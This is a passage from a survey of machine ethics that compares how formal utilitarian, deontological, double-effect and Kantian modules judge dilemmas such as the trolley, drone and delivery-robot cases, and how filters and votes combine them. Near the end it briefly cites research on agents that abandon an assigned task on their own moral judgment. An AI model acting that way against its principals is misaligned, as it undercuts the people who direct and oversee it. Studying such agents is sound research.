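One comparison in the example works well because it follows each principle over time. When the robot sees someone praise a cake, its belief that baking is permissible rises from 0.50 to 0.80 under double effect but stays at 0.50 under the utilitarian principle. The deaths count three times as much as the cake, whether each is good or bad, so the utilitarian verdict depends entirely on whether deaths are good. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether utilitarian people also find such praise uninformative.

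### Should the robot hesitate?

Under one proposal, a robot should signal uncertainty and ask for help when its principles differ. Whether this is cautious depends on which differences trigger the request. If any difference between the sets of options they permit is enough, the robot will hesitate at the trolley switch, even though all three principles permit throwing it. Because the trolley keeps moving, hesitating amounts to refraining, which the utilitarian principle forbids.

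A real robot can fail in a similar way. *Machine Ethics*, a set of course slides from the University of Edinburgh, describes an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues in which a robot protects stand-ins for humans by moving in front of them before they enter a dangerous area. When two stand-ins are equally far away, the robot may dither between them and save neither.

A better trigger would be having no option that all the modules permit. Of the three dilemmas, only the lying case meets this condition, and there nobody is in immediate danger and there is time to talk. It is less clear whom the robot should ask, since asking Mr. Smith for permission to deceive him about the junkyard would give the deception away.

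*Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (2017), by Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, tested whether people accept a conversation with the robot IMMANUEL about whether lying is permissible in a given situation. IMMANUEL first signalled uncertainty, then disagreed with whatever view the participant took, and finally asked for a justification. People with utilitarian leanings and people with deontological ones each produced arguments on both sides, so a robot that asked several of them for guidance might well end up with the disagreement it started with. In the study, the robot did not have to act on what participants told it.

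Expressing uncertainty can also make people view a robot less favorably. Stellmach and Lindner (2019), in *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, showed participants a video of a robot that explained a moral dilemma and suggested a decision, either with or without certainty. Participants who did not already know the dilemma blamed the uncertain robot significantly more. A second experiment suggested that they did so because the robot seemed more humanlike. An earlier pilot with 80 participants, summarized on Lindner's publications page, had similar results. These findings count against the assumption that people will always welcome a robot's doubts, though they hardly justify making a robot fake confidence.

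A robot using HERA could ask a better question than "What should I do?", because HERA's judgments record which conditions an action meets and which it violates. IMMANUEL can already explain that double effect rules out a lie because the lie uses a bad means. In Mr. Smith's case, the conflict depends on the utility of −1 assigned to his false belief. A robot could ask his family, or ask him in advance and in general terms, whether a harmless false belief that improves his health is bad for him. If the answer is no and the utility becomes 0, then by the paper's definitions double effect permits the lie, the lie dominates honesty, and all three modules permit lying. If the answer is yes, the conflict remains, because condition 4 forbids the lie even if the harm is tiny and the benefit to his health is large.

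## Judgments that can come out undetermined: the model of Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier

HERA's modules can only label an option permissible or forbidden, so "not applicable" served as a makeshift entry for refraining under double effect. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, make "undetermined" one of their model's standard outputs. They want a machine to judge each of its possible decisions by several theories and explain its judgments to a human operator.

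Each of their theory modules, which they call ethical frameworks, classifies a decision as acceptable (⊤), undetermined (?) or unacceptable (⊥). A decision is acceptable if it does not violate the framework's principles, unacceptable if it violates some of them, and undetermined if it cannot be determined whether it violates any. "Acceptable" therefore means permitted in the weak sense, and "undetermined" is an abstention about one decision.

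### How the model describes a choice

A state of the world is a list of facts, each of which has one of two opposed values, such as "five people alive" or "five people dead". A decision leads to an event, and the event changes some of the facts. In the footbridge case, the big man and the five people on the track start out alive. Pushing the man leads to the event "trolley hits the man", after which he is dead and the five are alive. Doing nothing leads to the event "trolley hits five people". Because doing nothing has its own event and effects, every module, including double effect, can evaluate it.

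The designer sorts the facts in each outcome into positive and negative ones. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that every human life counts equally, and that the agent knows all its possible decisions and all their effects.

### Where each framework can fail to decide

The utilitarian framework compares decisions by their positive facts and by their negative facts. If one of two decisions is preferable on both counts (the greater good and the lesser evil), it is acceptable and the other is unacceptable. Otherwise, both are undetermined. With more than two decisions, an acceptable one must be preferable to all the others on both counts, and a decision is unacceptable if any other is preferable to it on both counts.

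A judgment can be undetermined because no preference connects the facts being compared, as may happen with human lives and military equipment. But the rule also returns "undetermined" in cases where most utilitarians would have an answer. Suppose the trolley threatens one person on each track. Preference is strict in this model, so neither outcome is preferred to the other and both decisions are undetermined, although maximizing consequentialism permits both. The same happens when one decision does more good than the other but also more harm, because this module, unlike HERA's, does not compute totals.

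The deontological framework considers only the nature of a decision, which can be good, neutral or bad. Good and neutral decisions are acceptable and bad ones are unacceptable. As written, the framework can never return "undetermined", even though Bonnemains and colleagues concede that judging the nature of some decisions can be impossible. They ask, for instance, whether it is bad for an agent to do nothing when it witnesses a lie. Their earlier workshop paper, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (2016), included a fourth nature, "undetermined", which represented a lack of information and led to an undetermined judgment. The 2018 model omits this option, so a designer who doesn't know whether doing nothing is bad must still label it good, neutral or bad.

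In this model, the doctrine of double effect has three rules: the decision must be good or neutral in nature, no negative fact may be a means to a positive one, and the negative facts must be proportionate to the positive ones. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier leave out intention because they assume that the agent never wishes for anything bad.

Bonnemains and colleagues define a decision as acceptable under double effect when it breaks none of the three rules, but they give no formula that separates "unacceptable" from "undetermined". In their examples, one broken rule is enough for "unacceptable". If a decision passes two of the rules and nobody can check the third, their general definition implies "undetermined".

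Other versions of the doctrine handle an unchecked condition differently. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), which cites this model, treats an action as impermissible if it meets any of four conditions. A program that looks for these conditions and finds none will presumably permit the action, even if it left one unchecked. In the three-valued model, an unchecked condition prevents the action from being acceptable.

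### The drone dilemma, step by step

In Bonnemains and colleagues' own test case, an allied drone's task is to destroy an automated missile launcher programmed to target a strategic ammunition factory. Before the drone can do so, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the launcher working. If it instead carries on and destroys the launcher, the missile hits the shed and harms the civilians.

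| Decision | Positive facts | Negative facts |
|---|---|---|
| Interpose itself | civilians safe | drone destroyed, goal not reached, factory threatened |
| Pursue its goal | drone undamaged, goal reached, factory undamaged | civilians harmed |

The utilitarian framework requires comparing civilians with a drone, a mission and a factory. Without a preference between people and goods, neither comparison can be made, and both decisions are undetermined. In a second version, Bonnemains and colleagues sort facts into fields and rank the human field above the field of goods. Civilian safety is then preferable to each of the three positive facts on the other side, and each loss of goods is preferable to harm to civilians. This makes interposing acceptable and pursuing the goal unacceptable.

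For the deontological framework, they simply assume that both decisions are good, so both are acceptable.

Under double effect, both decisions therefore pass the first rule. Interposing fails the second because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians, so the decision is unacceptable. Bonnemains and colleagues question this result, asking whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. The verdict depends on classifying the drone's loss as a negative fact. If the designer treated the drone as expendable and left its loss unclassified, interposing would pass all three rules.

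Pursuing the goal passes the second rule, since the harm to civilians does nothing to protect the drone or the factory. Whether it passes the third depends on how one compares sets of facts. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory, but not to saving the drone. They offer two criteria:

- "Each for one" requires each negative fact to be proportionate to at least one positive fact. Pursuing the goal passes, because the factory is enough.
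- "One for each" requires every positive fact to have at least one negative fact that is proportionate to it. Pursuing the goal fails, because harm to civilians is out of proportion to an undamaged drone.

Under the second criterion, "One for each", extra benefits can make a decision fail and extra harms can make it pass. If the designer had listed the factory as the only benefit, the decision would have passed. In the workshop paper, Sam considers stealing a candy. If he steals it, he will feel guilty and someone will punish him. He finds the guilt proportionate to the candy, but not the punishment. "One for each" accepts the theft because the guilt is proportionate, but by the same definition it would reject the theft if Sam faced only the punishment. "Each for one" avoids this problem but never adds harms together, so any number of harms can pass if each is proportionate to some benefit.

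### Results for the three dilemmas

The two papers work through three dilemmas: the switch case in the workshop paper, the drone case in the 2018 paper, and the footbridge case in both.

| Dilemma | Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Move the switch | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| Switch | Do nothing | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| Footbridge | Push the man | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Footbridge | Do nothing | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ |
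| Drone, fields not ranked | Interpose itself | ? | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| Drone, fields not ranked | Pursue its goal | ? | ⊤ | ⊤ or ⊥ |
| Drone, people above goods | Interpose itself | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| Drone, people above goods | Pursue its goal | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊤ or ⊥ |

In the entries "⊤ or ⊥", ⊤ stands for "each for one" and ⊥ for "one for each". The framework gives a definite answer once the designer has chosen a criterion, so these entries are not undetermined judgments. The only undetermined judgments worked out in either paper are the two in the drone case without ranked fields, and the summary table in *Embedded ethics* omits them.

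In the switch case, all three modules accept moving the switch and differ only in strictness. In the footbridge case, no two modules share an acceptable decision. Double effect rejects both pushing and doing nothing, the latter because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved, so the case is a strict moral dilemma under this doctrine. This is strange, since people usually invoke double effect to explain why one may not push. If double effect gave no verdict on doing nothing, as in HERA's table, its conflict with the deontological framework would disappear.

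### Counting with and without the undetermined judgments

An undetermined judgment can be left out, so that the utilitarian module is not used in the drone case until someone ranks the fields. It can also be treated as a refusal, on the principle that a machine should do only what its modules judge acceptable. The table shows how many pairs of modules have no acceptable decision in common under each reading.

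| Dilemma | "?" left out | "?" as a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Footbridge | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Drone, not ranked, each for one | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Drone, not ranked, one for each | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Drone, ranked, each for one | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Drone, ranked, one for each | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In the drone case without ranked fields, the utilitarian module appears to conflict with both the deontological module and double effect. These apparent conflicts depend on the refusal reading, which gives the utilitarian module an empty permitted set, as if the case were a moral dilemma.

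In the rows with ranked fields, the utilitarian module can decide, and its conflict with the deontological module disappears because both accept interposing. Its conflict with double effect remains, because double effect forbids interposing under either criterion. The refusal reading therefore produces one false conflict and is right about the other only by chance. If the designer ranked goods above people, the utilitarian module would accept pursuing the goal, and so would double effect under "each for one".

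Counting matching labels gives a different result. In 2016, Bonnemains and colleagues measured the similarity of two frameworks as the share of decisions on which they give the same value, treating "undetermined" as a separate value. They found the consequentialist and deontological frameworks quite different, and double effect close to both. For the six decisions in the table, with the fields not ranked and "each for one", the utilitarian module and double effect match on 3 of 6 by this measure, on 3 of 4 if decisions marked "?" are left out, and on 4 of 6 if "?" counts as a refusal. The extra match is on interposing, which double effect forbids and the utilitarian module cannot judge. Counting "?" as a refusal therefore adds an agreement between two modules that are incompatible under that same reading.

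The readings lead to the same choice here in a system that picks the decision with the most acceptances, because the undetermined judgments fall on both decisions equally. Without ranked fields and under "each for one", pursuing the goal wins by two acceptances to one either way. Since the deontological module accepts both decisions, double effect alone decides the outcome, and the drone lets the missile harm the civilians. Ranking people above goods only brings the vote to a tie of two each. Under "one for each", the same ranking turns a tie into a two-to-one win for interposing.

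### Gaps in the theory, the model and the facts

In the model of Bonnemains and colleagues, the utilitarian framework has difficulty comparing the decisions because it lacks a preference between people and goods, which is a value judgment. They first attribute the difficulty to missing information, writing that the comparison is quite complicated without the number of civilians or the value of the factory. But these figures would not be enough, since they also say that facts from different fields are hardly comparable even when both are quantifiable.

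Utilitarians could disagree about whether this is also a gap in their theory. One who measures everything by well-being would ask how many people the loss of the factory would hurt, and would see the question mark as a defect of the model, which considers only the immediate effects of an event. One who thinks that lives and goods have no common measure would see it as the correct answer. Bonnemains and colleagues allow for the second view when they say that it may be hardly possible to define an order between two concepts. They also admit that ranking the fields can lead to questionable conclusions, because it ignores magnitude. For example, a minor injury to one civilian would outweigh the loss of any number of factories.

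The choice of facts can also make a judgment undetermined. In the footbridge case, Bonnemains and colleagues try adding "not becoming a murderer" to the positive facts of doing nothing, and assume that five lives are not preferable to it. Under "one for each", the positive facts of pushing then no longer beat those of doing nothing. Bonnemains and colleagues stop there, but their rule implies that the utilitarian verdict, which was definite before the addition, becomes undetermined for both decisions, since doing nothing still has the worse death toll.

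By contrast, the 2018 model never returns "undetermined" because facts are missing, since it treats all effects as known and certain. EthicAA's *Éthique et agents autonomes*, a white paper from a French research project in which Bonnemains and Tessier took part, warns that an agent may fail to recognize a dilemma if it does not detect a negative consequence. If the drone's sensors missed the civilians, pursuing the goal would appear to have no drawbacks.

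The reasoning software can also leave a judgment undetermined. Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties*, point out that in some logics an automatic prover may fail to show that an agent's behavior satisfies an ethical rule. When this happens, no one can tell whether the behavior breaks the rule or the prover has just not found the proof. They therefore look for a formal framework that leaves as few true formulas as possible unproven.

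Bonnemains and colleagues conclude from the gaps that no single framework is enough and that a machine should consult several. They mention voting systems, game theory and multi-criteria methods as possible ways to compare the judgments. Any of these would work better if the model gave the reason for each undetermined judgment, because the remedy depends on the cause. An operator can supply a missing preference between people and goods, but a prover that has run out of time needs a faster computer or a simpler question.

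## A Kantian module that requires the most help possible

The utilitarian module in the drone case could not single out an option. HERA's Kantian principle can have the opposite problem, singling out one option where Kant's theory, on a common reading, permits several.

Immanuel Kant based morality on one supreme principle, the categorical imperative, which he stated in several ways. Under the second formulation, agents must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* turns this requirement into a test that a program can run. Lindner and Bentzen call their version a rational reconstruction. They want it to be useful for machine ethics and do not claim that it is the correct interpretation of Kant.

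### Two readings of "treated as a means"

A Kantian causal agency model has the actions, consequences and equations of HERA's basic model but no utilities. Instead, the designer lists the moral patients (the persons who count morally, including the agent) and the goals of each action. The designer also records which actions and consequences affect which patients, and whether each effect is positive or negative, but not how large it is.

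An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none affects her negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of a means:

- Reading 1: an action treats a person as a means if the action, or something it causes, affects her and is also a but-for cause of one of the action's goals.
- Reading 2: an action treats a person as a means if the action, or anything it causes, affects her at all.

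The test permits an action if and only if everyone the action treats as a means is also treated as an end. Reading 2 counts everyone that Reading 1 counts as treated as a means, and sometimes more people, so it is never more lenient than Reading 1.

In one of the paper's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers to make Celia happy. In the equations, the gift makes Alice happy, and Alice's happiness makes Celia happy. Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness. Alice's happiness affects Alice and brings about that goal, so Bob treats her as a means under both readings. None of his goals affects her, so he does not treat her as an end, and the test forbids the gift. If the designer adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the test permits it.

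The flowers make nobody worse off, and Lindner and Bentzen note that utilitarianism and double effect would permit them. If Bob's only alternative is to give nothing, a utilitarian module permits only the gift and the Kantian module permits only giving nothing. These verdicts are incompatible, but adding one goal to Bob's list removes the conflict. Olson (2026) makes the related complaint in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that the test rests on an informal and subjective notion of who is affected.

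The two readings give different results in the trolley case. Under Reading 1, the bystander may throw the switch, because the death on the sidetrack is only a side effect and she does not treat the one person as a means. Under Reading 2, she does treat that person as a means, because she causes the death. Since none of her goals benefits the person, she may not throw the switch. Bentzen and Lindner add in the conference version of the paper that refraining passes the test under both readings, because it causes nothing in these models.

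### The meritorious principle

This leniency towards refraining is a problem when someone needs help. Suppose Alice is drowning and Bob can rescue her or refrain. The goal of the rescue is her survival, and refraining has no goal. Both options pass the test, since Bob does not use Alice by refraining. But Kant also writes that everyone should try to further the ends of others as far as he can. Lindner and Bentzen take this as a hint for an additional requirement, the meritorious principle, which requires choosing, among the actions that the test permits, one whose goals affect the most patients positively. The rescue benefits one patient through its goal and refraining benefits none, so Bob must rescue Alice.

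Let P be the set of options that pass the test, and let n(a) be the number of patients whom the goals of option a affect positively. Among the options in P, the agent must choose one with the highest n(a). The test always comes before the count, so an option outside P stays forbidden however many patients it would help. If several options in P tie, the agent may choose among them freely or at random.

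Strictly speaking, the principle specifies only what the agent should choose and does not label the other options. But Lindner and Bentzen describe the drowning model as showing "the impermissibility of not helping others", so it is fair to record the other options as forbidden.

The paper does not apply the meritorious principle to the trolley case, but the result follows from the definitions. The utilitarian module permits only throwing the switch.

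| Kantian module | Permitted in the trolley case | Relation to the utilitarian verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 1, test only | throw the switch, refrain | difference in strictness |
| Reading 1, then the meritorious principle | throw the switch | agreement |
| Reading 2, with or without the principle | refrain | incompatible |

The agreement under Reading 1 disappears if the numbers are reversed, so that the trolley threatens one person and the sidetrack holds five. If the bystander's goal in throwing the switch is to save the one, the five deaths are side effects, which Reading 1 ignores. Throwing the switch then benefits one patient through its goal and refraining benefits none, so the module requires her to kill five people to save one. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible further condition, that the agent protect as many people as possible from harm by circumstances. This might block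 the result, but they do not say how the condition would rank against the count of patients benefited.

### Latitude in the duty to help

Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties explains why helping needs separate treatment. *Kant and Overdemandingness I* (Saunders, Slater and Sticker, 2024) presents the standard account, which uses another formulation of the categorical imperative to test whether an agent could will that everyone act on her maxim, the policy behind her act. Lying promises fail this test because nobody would believe them if everyone felt entitled to make them. The duty not to make them is perfect and has priority over imperfect duties. A world in which nobody helps anyone is conceivable, but no one could rationally want to live in it. The duty to help is therefore imperfect, which means it requires the agent to adopt an end, in this case the happiness of others.

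The duty requires agents to adopt the end. Kantians agree that it leaves agents some choice of means, such as whether to give money or time, and often a choice of whom to help. They disagree about how much help it requires on a particular occasion, and whether an agent may decline to help for reasons of her own.

Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, argues that Kant's duty of beneficence does not require an agent to help at every opportunity, or to help as much as possible when she does help. Kant writes that the duty has in it "a latitude for doing more or less" and that the law holds for maxims, not for specific actions. Galvin also points out that Kant's argument rules out only a policy of never helping. An agent could instead adopt a policy of helping often, but not always and not when it is too burdensome. If everyone did the same, she might sometimes go without help, but she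 would not have willed that nobody help her, so there is no contradiction. The latitude still has limits, and Galvin doubts that a five-dollar check from Elon Musk to Oxfam would even count as beneficence.

Kleingeld (2019), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, defends a stricter reading. She cites Kant's statement that a wide duty permits us only to limit one maxim of duty by another, not to make exceptions to a maxim. On her view, a medical student may spend a week studying in a remote place and help nobody, because her duty to develop her talents limits her duty to help. She would still help an injured hiker who came to her door. Someone who stays at home just because he prefers to has no such excuse. Timmermann (2018), in *Autonomy, progress and virtue*, also denies that latitude makes Kant's ethics less demanding, though he does not think its demands are excessive.

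Galvin reads Kant's remark about limiting one duty by another as one example of a permitted omission, which fits awkwardly with Kant's word "only". He also concedes that a passage in Kant's drafts, which seems to require as much help as circumstances allow, is very hard to reconcile with his reading. In his favor, the stricter reading leaves almost no room for private pursuits, since an affluent person can nearly always help somebody, and Kant clearly thought that some choices were morally indifferent. Galvin claims only that the balance of evidence favors his reading, which seems right. The amount of help required is therefore contested, and a designer should decide it deliberately.

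### A robot with a free hour

Suppose a robot in an apartment building has a free hour, and three residents would each like their shopping carried upstairs. The robot can help none, one, two or three of them without harming anyone or breaking any other duty. Nobody is in danger, which matters because, as Saunders and colleagues note, an imperfect duty may sometimes strictly require a particular act.

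All four options pass the Kantian test under both readings, because the robot affects only the residents it helps, and helping them is its goal. The options help 0, 1, 2 and 3 residents, and the meritorious principle leaves only the last, so helping all three is obligatory. A utilitarian module that assigns +1 to each resident helped also makes this option obligatory, so the two modules' labels agree.

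On the latitude reading, the permitted set depends on how many people the robot must help this hour. If it must help at least one person, it may help one, two or three, and helping two or three is supererogatory. If it has already helped enough people this week, helping nobody is also permitted, and any help it gives is supererogatory.

| Kantian module | Numbers of residents it may help | Labels that differ from the utilitarian module's |
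|---|---|---|
| Meritorious principle | 3 | 0 |
| Latitude, some help due this hour | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Latitude, no help due this hour | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

With latitude, the theories therefore no longer agree on how much help is required. The robot can still satisfy both modules by helping all three residents, but the theories disagree about whether stopping at two would be wrong.

The stricter reading of Kant does not clearly restore the agreement. Saunders and colleagues quote a representative version, on which someone who can perform a beneficent act ought to do so unless she performs some other act that a duty prescribes. A robot that carries one resident's shopping satisfies this principle, even if it could have helped more. To reach the same verdict as the meritorious principle, a strict reader must also claim that more help always has more moral value and that only a competing moral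 consideration can justify giving less. Galvin thinks Timmermann is committed to something like this.

A permitted set for a single hour also represents the latitude reading poorly. If the module permits helping nobody in every hour, the robot could comply each time and never help anyone, a policy that Kant's argument rules out. The module would need to keep a record of what the robot has done, or judge policies. *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties* (2023) argues that fulfilling an imperfect duty consists in forming certain attitudes, so going beyond it means forming better attitudes than the minimum. On that view, the number of bags carried is at most indirect evidence of whether the robot has done its duty.

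Olson's logic shows that a formal Kantian module does not have to maximize. It evaluates maxims, each of which pairs an action with a purpose, and one of its examples is never helping others in order to have time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that every agent needs someone's help to stay alive. If the maxim were a universal law, nobody would help anybody, so the agent would be willing a world in which she is not alive. But she must be alive to will anything, which is a contradiction. The logic derives an obligation to help some agent or other, and Olson interprets it as a duty to help sometimes and to some extent. Carrying one resident's shopping would be enough to meet it. (If the agent is itself a robot, someone would have to replace the premise about staying alive.)

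On Galvin's reading, latitude leaves people room to pursue their own happiness. A carrying robot presumably has no happiness to pursue, so a designer could reasonably tell it to help all three residents. But this would be a decision about what robots are for, and it would not be evidence that Kantians and utilitarians agree about beneficence.

The meritorious principle can also make the two modules' verdicts incompatible. Suppose the robot has time either to carry a refrigerator for one resident, worth 10 in utility, or to carry small parcels for two others, worth 1 each. The utilitarian module permits only the refrigerator, while the meritorious principle counts the people helped and so permits only the parcels. On the latitude reading, the robot may do either, and the modules differ only in strictness. The meritorious principle therefore exaggerates the disagreement in this case, though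 it hides a disagreement when the benefits are equal.

The choice of condition can also change the result of a vote. In the example of the three bags of shopping, we can add a module whose only rule is that the robot must keep the last twenty minutes of the hour free, which leaves time to help at most two residents. If the Kantian module uses the meritorious principle, helping all three gets two votes, from the utilitarian and Kantian modules, and every other option gets one. If the Kantian module instead requires only some help this hour, helping one, two or three residents gets two votes each. Helping all three was the only option with a majority because the Kantian module used a maximizing condition that many Kantians would reject.

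## Prohibitions as a filter before ranking

HERA's Kantian module first excludes some options and then chooses among the rest. In other machine ethics systems, one part applies moral rules to discard options, and a separate part ranks those that remain. The second part can't recommend a discarded option because it never ranks one, but this doesn't mean that the theories behind the two parts agree.

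### The deontic filter

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) design a filter for a robot that looks after up to three hospital patients. Patients call the robot for tasks ranging from fetching water to resuscitating someone, without telling it how urgent the task is. The robot can answer the request or recharge its battery.

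Baum and colleagues first consider a robot that only maximizes expected utility. Suppose it has enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but not to reach the charging station afterwards, and it expects more emergencies later. Recharging could then have the higher expected utility. They think the robot should stay and save the patient. They add that even ethicists who disagree would probably not want anyone to build a robot that leaves, because people who saw it leave would stop trusting it.

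Their alternative is a set of principles, each of which is a conditional: if the world is in a certain state, then the options have a certain order. A principle permits the options at the top of its order. A simple prohibition fits this format if it puts the forbidden option at the bottom and ties all the others above it. The principles themselves also have a priority order, in which several can share a rank. The deontic filter computes the permitted set in three steps:

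1. It finds the principles whose conditions hold.
2. It keeps only those with the highest rank.
3. It permits the options that all of these principles permit.

Lower-ranked principles have no effect whenever a higher-ranked one applies, even if they could narrow the choice further. Suppose the highest principle permits actions A and B, and a lower one forbids B. The filter permits both actions, and the robot may then choose B because it has higher utility, even though A would have satisfied both principles.

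For the hospital robot, the filter requires answering urgent requests. It requires recharging if a request has low priority and the robot could not complete it and still return to the charging station. In all other cases, the robot may either answer the request or recharge. The robot then takes the permitted option with the highest expected utility, choosing at random if there is a tie.

These utilities reward the robot for completing tasks and penalize it for running out of power. The second stage therefore measures how well the robot does its job rather than applying a second moral theory, so this system alone doesn't show whether two theories agree. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) draws a distinction that helps explain why filters suit prohibitions. It treats pursuing a moral goal as an optimization task, whereas moral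 constraints mostly leave an agent free to pursue its own goals within them. Unlike such constraints, a duty to answer urgent requests leaves the second stage nothing to choose.

### Three tests for an action plan

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) proposes a system in which the ranking comes from a moral theory. The system tests action plans, each made up of an action and the reasons the agent takes to justify it. A plan is ethical only if it passes all three of the system's tests.

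An agent passes the generalization test if she can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way while her reasons still held. A thief who takes a watch from an open display because she wants it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install security, and she could no longer get away with it.

The autonomy test forbids a plan that the agent must believe to be inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. The test permits pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car he hasn't noticed, because he planned to cross only if no cars were coming.

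The utilitarian test requires a plan to produce at least as much expected utility as the alternatives. In one sentence, Kim and colleagues describe the alternatives as any other available plan, which would make this ordinary maximizing consequentialism. But their formula is narrower. It requires

u(A) ≥ u(A′) for every available A′ that passes the generalization and autonomy tests.

They also write that only actions satisfying the other principles count as options for maximizing utility. An honest action therefore cannot fail the utilitarian test just because a theft would be more profitable.

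In one of Kim and colleagues' driving examples, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking passes the autonomy test because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind will avoid a collision, even if this is improbable. Not braking fails because she cannot believe that hitting the pedestrian is consistent with his plans. Kim and colleagues conclude that she should brake, and that the other tests are unnecessary because only one plan is left. By the same reasoning, she should brake even if a minibus were behind her and its passengers were very likely to be hurt. A utilitarian who compared both plans, instead of considering only the one that passed, might disagree. Skipping the other tests also assumes that some plan is always ethical. If braking failed the generalization test, the driver would have no ethical plan.

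The filter also partly depends on utility. Interfering with someone's plan violates their autonomy only if the plan is ethical, and Kim and colleagues count a plan that fails the utilitarian test as unethical. But applying the utilitarian test requires knowing which plans respect autonomy. Kim and colleagues describe the definition as recursive, so a programmer would have to make sure that the recursion ends.

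### Maximizing before and after the filter

Suppose a delivery robot is carrying medicine to a patient. It can cut across a private garden (option A), go round by road (option B) or wait for someone to collect the medicine (option C). The utilities are 10, 6 and 2, and a rule forbids the robot from entering private property.

| How the utilitarian module compares options | It permits | The rule permits | Both permit |
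|---|---|---|---|
| With every alternative | A | B, C | none |
| Only among those that pass the rule | B | B, C | B |
| By Kim and colleagues' formula | A, B | B, C | B |

If the module maximizes before the filter, the verdicts are incompatible. If it maximizes afterwards, going by road satisfies both modules.

The last row treats the rule as one of the first two tests. The formula restricts the alternatives but not the action being tested, so A passes with a utility of 10, against 6 and 2 for the permitted options. This does not affect the final choice, because A still fails the rule. But a program that recorded each test separately would report a difference in strictness, even though a utilitarian who considered all three options would permit only A.

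Filtering before or after maximizing utility gives the same final choice if at least one option with the highest utility passes the filter. The two orders give different results only when the filter excludes all of these options, which is when maximizing consequentialism and the rule are incompatible. Filtering first therefore hides every conflict between the theory and the rule, as long as at least one option passes the filter.

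*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) gives a working example. It uses Juno, a cognitive agent system that contains HERA's ethical reasoners, to run a smart home that can switch on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. With only the utilitarian reasoner, the home switches the console on whether a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. In a second version, the Kantian reasoner first rules out options and the utilitarian reasoner chooses from the rest. This version still switches the console on when the parent wants to wrap presents, which benefits the children. When the parent wants to watch television, the Kantian reasoner rules out the console because it would use the children merely as a means. The utilitarian reasoner then chooses something else, and the final output does not show that it would have ranked the console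 higher.

### Does filtering resolve the conflict?

Filtering first leaves the delivery robot with a permitted action, but it changes the utilitarian theory. A maximizing consequentialist thinks going by road is wrong because it does 4 units less good than crossing the garden. A rule against crossing the garden wouldn't change her mind unless breaking it had bad consequences that the utilities left out. In the filtered system, adding the rule changes the utilitarian module's output for going by road from forbidden to obligatory, although the consequences are the same.

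Kim and colleagues note that utilitarians often regard maximizing utility as the only ethical principle, and say they adopt a different version of utilitarianism to make it consistent with their other two principles. The agreement is therefore a premise of their system and should not be cited as evidence that utilitarians and Kantians converge.

A utilitarian might still support building the filter. Robots that trespass whenever doing so has the higher utility could lose people's trust, much like the hospital robot that leaves a dying patient so it can recharge. But if that loss of trust belongs in the calculation, the utility of crossing the garden should be lower. If it fell below 6, the maximizing module would choose the road without the filter, and there would be no conflict to resolve.

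The filter distorts scalar consequentialism less. When the robot chooses the best option that passes the rule, the theory still ranks A above B above C, and by its measure the robot did 4 units less good than it could have.

Filtering first seems reasonable for a system that has to act, if its designers think that rules should take priority. A system that has to report disagreement should also run the utilitarian module on the full list of options. How a designer combines theories matters, as well as which ones she includes. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) used a simulated search-and-rescue problem to test agents that may abandon an assigned task for moral reasons. Two of the agents shared utilitarian and deontological foundations but treated their task commitments very differently.

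### Ethically compliant autonomous systems and the price of morality

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, apply the filter to whole policies. A policy specifies what the system will do in every state it might reach. A moral principle labels each policy moral or immoral, and the system looks for the moral policy with the highest value:

maximize V(π) subject to ρ(π),

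where π is a policy, V(π) is its value for the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy is moral. As with the hospital robot, the value measures success at a task, such as reaching an office quickly.

They also define a price of morality, which is the largest difference in value, over all states, between the best policy without the moral constraint and the best moral policy. If we treat the delivery robot's choice as a single step, the price of morality for the garden rule is 10 − 6 = 4. Reporting this figure preserves some of the information that filtering usually discards.

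In simulations, Svegliato and colleagues give a self-driving car simplified versions of three ethical theories. The divine command version allows no chance of entering a forbidden state, such as driving above the speed limit. The version based on prima facie duties, which can conflict, requires the expected total penalty for neglected duties to stay within a tolerance. The virtue ethics version permits only actions that match those of a moral exemplar. On one route, raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 reduces the value lost to the duty constraint from about 16 percent of the unconstrained policy's value to 8 percent.

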